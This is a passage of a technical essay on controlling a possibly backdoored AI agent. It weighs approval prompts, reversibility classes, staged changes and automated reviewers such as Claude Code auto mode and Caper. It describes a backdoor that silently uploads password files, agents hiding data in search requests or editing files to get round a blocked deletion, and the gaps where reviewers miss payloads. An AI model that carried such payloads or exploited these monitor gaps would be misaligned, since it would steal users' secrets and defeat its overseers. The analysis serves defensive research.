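*Are You Sure?* (2026) comes closer, because its 303 participants worked with a compromised agent that tried to deceive them. They were widely susceptible. But being misled by an agent is different from failing to notice an extra tool call, so the study doesn't show how often people would catch a payload either.

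In Anthropic's test, the dangerous command replaced the one the tester was expecting. With SilentCall, the expected call usually arrives along with the upload, which could make the upload easier or harder to catch. A person may approve both calls if one prompt covers them, but may notice that nobody requested the upload if each call has its own prompt.

The backdoor would also give people more than one chance to notice, since SilentCall's agents emitted the upload on almost every triggered request. If a person catches each upload with probability *p*, and each decision is independent, the chance of catching at least one in *n* attempts is

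1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At Anthropic's overall rate of 13.6%, the chance passes one half at the fifth attempt. At the 5% rate for long sessions, it takes 14 attempts. These figures are optimistic because they assume each decision is independent, and someone who has approved a command once will probably approve it again.

Catching a later attempt would help the company discover the backdoor, but it wouldn't recover passwords that had already been stolen. To prevent the theft, a person has to be asked about the first upload and reject it. If a quarter of sessions ran without prompts and people caught 13.6% of the uploads in the rest, they would stop about 10% of first attempts. That estimate combines figures from different groups of people, and it would be lower if it accounted for rules that let commands run without a prompt.

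## Which actions should wait for approval, and what should the prompt show?

People miss most of the dangerous requests they review, and probably miss more as prompts accumulate, so a company should require approval only for actions where catching a bad one matters a lot. These are actions that the company can't undo, that could cause a large loss, that affect other people, or that disclose data.

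Agent designers already use similar tests. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system that keeps a person involved while an agent works, an action needs approval if it is irreversible or could be harmful. Sending an email, submitting a form and buying something all need approval, but typing a search query doesn't unless the query is sensitive.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios to test when an agent should ask. Many come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a picture to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Three computer-science students labeled every scenario, and they agreed only moderately on whether the agent should go ahead (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A company therefore can't assume that everyone knows which actions are consequential, and has to write down its criteria.

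The harness should apply those criteria, because agents are poor judges of when to ask. All ten models in Pochampally's tests paused to ask less often when they carried out a task than when they judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent to delete one file without checking first, and the agent saved a note that this user wanted no approval requests, "even for irreversible actions". Neither case involved a backdoor, but a backdoor could make an agent stop asking as soon as its trigger appears.

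### What counts as reversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes: those that have no effect, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for at a known cost, those that need another person's help to reverse, and those that are irreversible. Under the suggested policy, the agent acts alone in the first two classes and asks for approval in the other three, although a budget approved in advance can cover actions it can compensate for.

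An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. A payment can't be exactly undone because the company needs the supplier's help to get the money back. An email can't be either, because deleting the company's copy doesn't make the recipient forget it.

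Reading a file can be the first step in an irreversible leak, so it may not belong in the safest class even though it changes nothing. If the accounts agent reads the bank credentials and a later call sends them out, restoring a backup won't make them secret again. The later call can also look like a read, as when the agents in Zhang and Pei's study hid personal data in the address of a search request.

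Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore keeps a record of the session. Once the agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the company has approved the destination. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to one tool call. Their rule would have required approval for that call in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reads from writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it produced 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra detections came from treating web page fetches as a way to send data out. Nobody answered these simulated requests, so the replay doesn't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

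The classes are hard to apply consistently. One of the researchers reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help. He agreed with the researchers' draft classification for only 75 of them, and rated most of the others as harder to reverse than the draft had.

### Sorting the accounts agent's actions

An action that is easy to reverse may still need approval. If an agent changes a supplier's account number to an attacker's, staff can correct it in seconds, but they will have lost every payment made before they noticed. The table applies all four criteria.

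| Action | Can the company undo it? | What could go wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Nothing to undo unless the data leaves | A later call discloses bank details | Run, and limit where data can go |
| Draft the email to the auditor | Yes | Very little | Run |
| Send the totals | No | The auditor relies on false figures | Compute the totals in ordinary code, then send |
| Pay up to $5,000 for an approved invoice | Only if the supplier cooperates | A modest loss | Run after a delay, within a daily limit |
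| Pay more than $5,000, or pay without an approved invoice | Only if the supplier cooperates | A large or unexplained loss | Ask |
| Change a supplier's account number | Yes, but not the payments already made | Many payments go to a thief | Leave to staff |
| Upload a file with `run_shell` | No | An outsider gets the company's passwords | Refuse |

Only one row leads to a prompt. The upload is more dangerous, but the harness can block it automatically because the job never requires it. A prompt is most useful when the action is sometimes right, the loss could be large, and a person has relevant information that the rules don't cover.

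### When a prompt is worth its cost

A simple rule helps to decide which actions meet that description. Let *q* be the chance that a request is harmful, *d* the chance that the person catches a harmful one, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *c* the cost of asking. Without a prompt, the expected loss from one request is *q* × *L*. A prompt prevents a fraction *d* of that loss, so the company should ask when

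*q* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one large payment request in 10,000 is harmful and would cost the company $50,000. The expected loss is then $5 per request. Answering an approval prompt takes 20 seconds of an employee's time, which costs $0.25 at $45 an hour. The value of asking depends on what share of harmful requests the employee catches.

| Chance of catching a harmful request | Expected loss prevented | Gain after the $0.25 cost |
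|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.25 |
| 13.6%, the overall rate in Anthropic's test | $0.68 | $0.43 |
| 5%, the rate there after 50 or more prompts | $0.25 | $0.00 |

The same prompt is worth ten times its cost to an attentive reviewer and nothing to a tired one.

Companies rarely know *q*, especially for backdoors. They can turn the rule around and calculate how common harmful requests would have to be for a prompt to pay for itself:

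*q* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful requests, prompting them about a request that could lose $50,000 is worthwhile when more than about one such request in 27,000 is harmful. For a possible $200 loss, the threshold is about one in 109. A company that expects a far lower rate of harmful $200 payments shouldn't require approval for each one, but it still needs a daily limit on their total.

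The rule leaves out wrongful refusals. If people refuse a fraction *f* of harmless requests and each refusal costs *W*, the condition becomes

*q* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *q*) × *f* × *W*.

Suppose people refuse 3% of harmless requests, and each refusal costs $10 in late fees and extra work. That adds an average of $0.30 to the cost of each prompt. With a 13.6% catch rate, each prompt still saves a net $0.13, but with a 5% catch rate it now loses $0.30.

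The rule also treats each prompt separately, although each one may reduce the attention people give to the next. At the 17% catch rate seen early in Anthropic's test sessions, the payment prompt would be worth $0.85 before costs. If 50 trivial prompts lowered the rate to 5%, that value would fall by $0.60, and the company would also have paid for the time spent answering them. The size of this effect is uncertain, but it is a reason to remove prompts whose value barely exceeds their cost.

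The rule can't account for an attacker who keeps each payment below the threshold for requiring approval. An average rate of harmful requests, such as one in 10,000, can also mislead, because a backdoor may cause none for a year and then one in every task.

### Checking during a long task

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how often an agent should pause during a long task so that someone can check its work. Checking every step wastes time, but if people check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

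Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimize the expected time to finish correctly. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. In simplified notation, the expected remaining time is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*₀ × *R*(*j*) + Σₘ *P*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *R*(*m* − 1)].

*C* is the time the check takes, and *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *k*. *P*₀ is the chance that the agent has made no mistake since step *i*, and *P*ₘ is the chance that its first mistake was at step *m*. *D*ₘ is the time needed to find that mistake, correct it and repeat the affected steps. The program works backwards from the last step, finding the best next checkpoint from each position.

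The researchers tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and by 2% when it made it in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late.

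This schedule suits ordinary mistakes much better than backdoors. It accounts only for lost time, which is enough if repeating the work repairs the damage, but repeating the work can't undo the theft of a password. It also includes fewer checks when the agent is more accurate. Zhou and colleagues propose updating the accuracy estimate as the agent succeeds or fails, but a backdoored agent could work perfectly for months and be checked less often by the time its trigger appears. They suggest that future systems include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's record. For an irreversible action, the check has to come before the action runs.

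### Staging changes

A company can also let the agent work without interruption but keep its changes provisional. Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed the 290 reports of file misuse, built a file system called YoloFS that does this:

1. The agent edits, renames and deletes files as usual, but YoloFS stores the changes separately and leaves the originals alone.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and tells the agent which files the command changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
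3. When the task ends, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can do neither.

Staging doesn't work for reading secrets, because a read can't be undone. YoloFS pauses before a sensitive read and shows the user a prompt naming the file and the operation. The user's answer can be saved as a rule for that file, whichever command tries to open it. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the read.

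Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three, but a user could still have rejected them because they were provisional. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often.

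A backdoored agent can't be expected to undo its own payload's changes, so those eight corrections are weak evidence of containment. The relevant protection is that only the user can commit changes, so the agent could damage the provisional copies but not the originals. However, YoloFS covers only files, and a payload with permission to read a secret could send it over the network before the final review.

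The accounts agent could stage its payments in the same way, adding them to a batch that an employee releases at the end of the day. One review replaces many prompts, and the employee can see patterns that would be hard to spot in single requests, such as three payments to the same supplier. The employee might skim a long list, so the software should put unusual payments at the top.

### Undo and delay

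Undoing an agent's action afterwards requires no advance review, but it can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a person edited it later, and restoring the saved original erased the person's edit every time. A merge program removed the agent's changes and kept the person's when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

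*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems designed so that their actions can be undone. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the work fails, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate agent to undo. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change, and even fewer offered a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

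Undoing an action also depends on someone noticing the harm, and SilentCall's agents left it out of their replies. The saved copies must be kept where the agent can't delete them. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete.

Delayed execution leaves time to cancel an irreversible action. The payment service could hold each of the accounts agent's smaller payments for a day, during which an employee or another program can stop it. The agent can keep working in the meantime, as in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), where an agent is told that a call is pending and does other work until the decision arrives.

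If a date triggers the same backdoor at many companies, a delay also gives the first company that notices it time to warn the others before their payments go through. But a delay helps only if someone checks the pending actions, and an urgent payment may not be able to wait.

### Reviewing a plan

A user can approve the agent's plan before it begins, which takes one decision instead of many. Zhou and colleagues recommend this for catching misunderstandings about the goal, since early mistakes waste the most time. If the accounts agent plans to pay every invoice in the inbox, including disputed ones, the employee can correct the plan before the agent pays anything.

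Reviewing a plan can't reveal a payload that the agent adds later. The agent could present an honest plan to pay three invoices and email the totals, then carry it out and also upload a password file. The trigger might not appear until after the user has approved the plan. Plan review can contain a backdoored agent only if the harness blocks any call outside the approved plan.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, go further and compare an action's actual result with the approved one. In their example, the approved result is that invoice 4711 changes from "pending" to "paid", but the agent's update also triggers a hidden database rule that creates a notification. Their system, EffectMatch, makes the changes in a private transaction that the database can still cancel, finds the extra notification, and cancels both changes. In tests on 206 business tasks, it accepted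 every correct result and stopped every incorrect one the researchers tried.

This would catch additions that a plan leaves out, but only where EffectMatch can observe or block every way the agent could change something. It can't recall a payment that an outside bank has already accepted, so it stops the work that depends on the payment. The description of the approved result also has to come from the user or the company's software, because a backdoored agent could include the payload in a description it wrote.

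### What the prompt should show

When the company does ask, the content of the prompt affects how many harmful requests people catch. Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger for requests that look harmless without the task's history, like the earlier one to send `report.csv` to the auditor. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact call, and summarizes in a sentence or two what the call would do in light of the earlier steps. The reviewer can open the records behind the summary. The reviewer also has to judge whether the action breaks the user's instruction, because the ledger gives no verdict.

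The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four prompts. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about harmful requests and six about harmless ones, for a total of 960.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's instruction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
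| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved harmful requests 30.8 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and 22.5 of those points came from giving them more facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the remaining 8.3 points measure the benefit of organizing them. That benefit is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger showed no advantage over the log for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

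With the payment figures used earlier, switching from the short description to the ledger would prevent another $1.54 of expected loss per request. The extra 17 seconds would cost $0.21 and the additional wrongful refusals about $0.58, leaving a gain of about $0.75. The gain would probably be smaller at work, where harmful requests are rarer than in the study. For a possible $200 loss, the ledger would cost far more than it saved. Participants also found the ledger more demanding, which is another reason to reserve it for important actions.

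### The monitor behind the ledger

The ledger's summary is only as reliable as the software that produces it. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records each tool call and its effects, ignores the agent's own account, and tracks which files were used to make each new file. When it lacks the evidence to determine whether an action is safe, it reports "unknown" instead of assuming that it is.

In a separate test without participants, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and reported the other six as unknown. It raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. The monitor found 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when it had a record of those steps, but only 20% without it.

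The researchers then let the monitor block actions by itself. In tests with planted instructions, the number of runs with an unauthorized action fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. These agents had no known backdoors, but the monitor checks recorded actions regardless of their cause. With part of the record removed, the monitor detected only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking every unknown case reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

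Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software block clear violations and send unknown cases to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. They also warn that people may trust a confident but wrong summary, and they haven't tested whether reviewers would notice the error.

### Tying the approval to the action

A prompt protects the company only if the action that runs is the one the person saw. The harness should therefore show the recorded call instead of the agent's description. Before their main study, Zhou and colleagues had eight people use commercial agents, and the most common error was a mismatch between the agent's description and its action. In one case, the agent's list of steps gave a start date of July 4, but the agent had selected July 9. A backdoored agent could create such mismatches on purpose.

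The approval must also cover the exact arguments. *PCM* (2026), which describes a message format for agents, explains that an approval containing only a call's identifier doesn't establish what the person approved, because the agent chooses the identifier. The record has to link the approval to the tool and the arguments. *Agent-First Tool API* saves the complete call when it requests approval and later runs the saved copy, so the agent can't change it.

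An approval should also work only once. *Agenra* (2026) uses a permit that is valid only for one operation with one set of arguments and expires after one attempt, even if the tool fails. Without the single-use limit, a backdoored agent could use the approval for one payment to make several.

The harness has to ask again if anything the person relied on changes, including file contents and outside circumstances as well as the arguments. An approval to send `report.csv` should cover the file's contents, or the agent could replace them while the request is pending. EffectMatch cancels an approval to pay an invoice if the company blocklists the supplier before the payment runs.

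For the accounts agent, a prompt that meets these requirements might look like this:

```
Pay Northgate Paper $6,400.00

Account          40718822 (matches company records)
Invoice          NP-2231
Purchase order   None found
Paid this month  $1,800.00
Instruction      "Pay approved supplier invoices"

[Refuse and stop the agent]   [Refuse]   [Pay once]
```

The harness gets the amount and account from the pending call and looks up the other facts in the company's records. None of the text comes from the agent's explanation. The missing purchase order gives the employee a specific reason to investigate, and no button is highlighted by default.

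## Can an automated reviewer take over the approvals?

Even a well-designed approval prompt works only if someone reads it, and an agent can make more requests than anyone will read carefully. An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of a person. The most closely studied example is auto mode in Claude Code.

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for Pro, Max and Team customers in most Claude apps the following week.

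### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a tool call passes through fixed rules and then, if necessary, two stages of review:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and calls that match the user's own narrow permissions. Auto mode sets aside broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
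2. Another fixed rule allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that developers can review those changes later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands and web requests. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the call, the reviewer examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

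The reviewer has to judge what a call would do as well as how it is worded, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and changing systems that other people use. The user's request can authorize some of these actions, but anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized, so "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

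Anthropic later added "hard denies" for actions such as sending code or secrets outside, which the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over the decisions, or the run ends if nobody is available. For a suspect model, the run should end at the first blocked upload of a password file, as with a refused `run_shell` call.

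Settings inside a project folder can't turn on auto mode or switch off permission checks, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. This restriction matters because the agent can edit files in that folder without review.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose and the results that tools return.

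Removing the prose prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by describing an upload of credentials as a routine backup. Removing tool results keeps out hostile instructions from web pages and files. (A separate scanner checks those results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.)

Anthropic also found that the reviewer did worse at catching overreach when it received the prose and tool results. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

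The drawback is that the reviewer lacks facts it may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or invented it. The reviewer would have the same problem with the accounts agent's payment of 4,900 that nobody owes. It would see an instruction to pay approved invoices and a plausible payment to Northgate Paper, but not the invoice data that would show the payment was wrong.

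The harness can supply some of the missing facts without passing on anything the agent wrote. Anthropic now tells the reviewer whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. For a payment, the harness could show that the company's records contain no matching purchase order.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic tested the original reviewer on three sets of actions: harmless ones from its employees' ordinary work, real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards, and synthetic data thefts.

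| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real overreach missed, of 52 | Data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage rechecks only the calls that the filter blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It also clears some dangerous calls by mistake. A company that distrusts its model might reasonably accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

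With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

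In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands (937). It did no worse in longer sessions. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that testers refused. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

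Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose the mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

### Tests that Anthropic arranged with outsiders

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again with others that Anthropic had never received. Across both groups of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

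Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of only 0.09% of the time with permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what a reviewer can add, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. A backdoored model wouldn't resist its own payload, so the company deploying it would depend entirely on the reviewer and other controls.

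In August 2026, an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in a small number of runs, according to the blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. The response recommended operating-system isolation and network limits.

### Ambiguous requests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests with a clear purpose but an uncertain scope. One request is to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs have similar names. The other requests involve deleting code branches, restarting services and removing stored files.

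Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. A Claude Opus model judged whether each one stayed within what the user had authorized, and a human checker agreed with the Opus model's judgment on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

| | All actions | Actions the reviewer checked | File edits it never received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 142 | 91 | 51 |
| Unsafe actions allowed | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) |
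| Safe actions | 111 | 69 | 42 |
| Safe actions blocked | 22 (19.8%) | 22 (31.9%) | 0 |

The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so the reviewer made little difference overall.

The edits went unreviewed because of the rule that allows changes inside the project folder. When the usual command for deleting stored files wasn't available, the agent edited the file that listed them, which had the same effect in this simulation. Most real projects probably don't control live systems through such files. Where they do, a backdoor could cause damage through an edit the reviewer never checks.

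Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also left out data theft and tested a version that predates Anthropic's later improvements. Their results are most relevant to payloads that stay close to the user's request, such as deleting one branch too many, and less so to uploading passwords, which is much easier to distinguish from the task.

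### Calls the task doesn't need

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measured how much a defense would allow beyond what a task requires, whether or not an agent would ever attempt it. They took the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and generated thousands of calls that those tasks didn't need, from checking a bank balance to paying an attacker. Each call *c* has a weight *w*(*c*) between 1 and 27, depending on how far its effects reach and whether anyone can undo them. The score is

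leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over the unneeded calls allowed ÷ Σ *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls offered.

A perfect defense would score 0, and one that allowed everything would score 1. Auto mode scored 0.30, only slightly better than the 0.36 for a plain allowlist of the tools each task needs. Four other defenses, including Progent, scored between 0.08 and 0.13. Auto mode also allowed every call needed for 74 of 581 attacks.

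In return, auto mode interfered very little. It refused four to eight of 316 legitimate calls, depending on the run. Agents completed 89.0% of their tasks with it, compared with 92.4% without it.

This score is useful for judging a defense against backdoors because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. But the comparison puts auto mode at a disadvantage, because Anthropic designed it to stop harmful actions in coding work, not unnecessary ones in banking or travel. The researchers' own rules also determined 73% of the labels across the full test set, without confirmation from AgentDojo.

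To get a verdict on each call, the researchers added an instruction to the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever runs the agent) telling it to make that call. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. The reviewer evidently treats user messages as strong evidence of consent, so the harness must ensure that only the user can write them. This is harder when one agent delegates to another, because the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's message. Auto mode therefore checks those instructions before the second agent starts.

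### SilentCall's runtime monitor

Pallakonda and colleagues, who built the SilentCall backdoor, also tested a two-stage reviewer against its payload. First, a small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each tool call safe, warning or critical, based on the call alone. In the recommended setup, only critical calls go to a larger judge model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

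The researchers trained the classifier on 11,671 other tool calls, none of which contained the payload. They tested the monitor on 10,007 shell calls from the conversations used to train the backdoored models.

| Monitor | Payloads caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
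| Classifier, then gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier, then Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on only one malicious payload, an upload command placed in many different conversations. The perfect scores therefore show that the monitor recognizes that command consistently, but they provide no estimate of how many other payloads it would catch. An upload to an unfamiliar destination is also among the easier payloads to recognize, and the classifier might not rate a duplicate payment through `pay_invoice` as critical.

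The smallest judge cleared two payloads that the classifier had flagged. As in auto mode, the second stage reduces false alarms at the risk of letting a dangerous call through.

A company would still have some false alarms. If an agent made 5,000 harmless calls a year, a rate of 1.73% would mean about 87 wrongful blocks, compared with about 20 at auto mode's published 0.4%. Either number is small enough that an employee could investigate every block, which could reveal a backdoor. A busy coding agent, though, might make 5,000 calls in a few days.

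### Running the command before judging it

A reviewer that reads only a command can't know what the command will do. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project's build file can define it to delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper to solve this problem by running the command first:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment where the agent works.
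2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records which files the command changed, which protected files it read, and which outside servers it tried to contact.
4. A reviewing model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
5. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

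The researchers compared Caper with other systems on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 coding tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each YoloFS-Ext task has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool.

| | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
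|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

For the auto mode row, the researchers ran Claude Code with a GLM model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result tests auto mode's design but not the reviewing model that Anthropic's customers use.

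Observing the actual effects lets Caper's reviewer distinguish a dangerous tool from a safe one. Without the report of those effects, the reviewer allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model predicted the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. The report raises the average cost of a task only slightly, from $0.017 to $0.019, and the typical review takes about three seconds.

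An upload like SilentCall's should be easy to spot in such a report, which would show that the command read a credentials file and tried to contact an outside server. The attempt would fail because the network is off. Nobody has tested Caper on a backdoored model, though, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a command could behave differently when it detects a test environment or runs later. Several commands that each look innocent can also add up to harm.

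Caper covers only shell commands whose effects it can contain, which excludes real payments. For the accounts agent, it would be most useful if the company had to keep `run_shell`.

### Steady attention and shared blind spots

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and it costs far less than an employee's time. In the earlier example, asking a person about a possible $200 loss was worthwhile only if more than one request in 109 was harmful. Suppose an automated review costs one cent, catches 89% of harmful requests, and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones at a cost of $10 each. It would be worthwhile if more than about one request in 3,600 was harmful, so a company could use it on many actions that would never justify asking a person. But the 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands, and the rate would probably be much lower for an ordinary-looking payment.

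The reviewer's consistency is a disadvantage when it makes a mistake. People differ, so one employee may question a payload that another approves. If thousands of companies use the same reviewer, a payload that gets past it at one company will probably get past it at most of the others. A dishonest publisher could also choose a payload that a widely available reviewer tends to allow. The published miss rates don't account for an attacker who does this.

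The reviewer isn't perfectly consistent either. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their *Ajar* tests with identical inputs, any two auto mode runs made the same decision on 95% to 96% of calls. Fixed rules are therefore the better control for anything the company can define exactly, such as which bank accounts are permitted.

With automated review, people also look at the agent's work less often. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is convenient, but an employee who rarely looks has fewer chances to notice something the reviewer missed.

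### Why the suspect model can't review itself

Like a model that writes permission rules, the reviewer should not share the agent's weights or come from the same publisher. Otherwise, the date that triggers the agent to upload a password file could also trigger the reviewer to approve the upload, even if the reviewer has strict instructions.

The tests of auto mode with a GLM agent and an OpenAI reviewer show that a company can combine an agent and a reviewer from different sources. In Anthropic's usual arrangement, the same company supplies both, which can work well against mistakes and prompt injection but gives less protection if someone has tampered with the models at their common source.

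The agent also must not be able to change the reviewer's instructions or decide which calls the reviewer receives. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness in YoloFS, the staging system that reports file changes to the agent. When they tested it without a person's final review, the agent had to decide whether to undo the damage, and 35.3% of the hidden-damage tasks still ended in harm.

### What developers still leave to people

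Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It describes auto mode as a poor substitute for careful review of these changes, as opposed to the hurried approvals Anthropic measured.

Some customers keep other decisions for themselves. Vorwerck interviewed users at three companies for Anthropic's blog, so the vendor selected these examples. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and verifies every tool call by hand.

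Nuro and Gusto also limit what reaches the reviewer. Nuro's engineers use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Gusto sends calls to outside tools through a proxy that enforces narrow permissions.

For the accounts agent, fixed rules and a few approval prompts already cover the riskiest actions. An automated reviewer would have more to do for a software-engineering agent, whose shell commands are too varied for exact rules and too numerous for a person to check.
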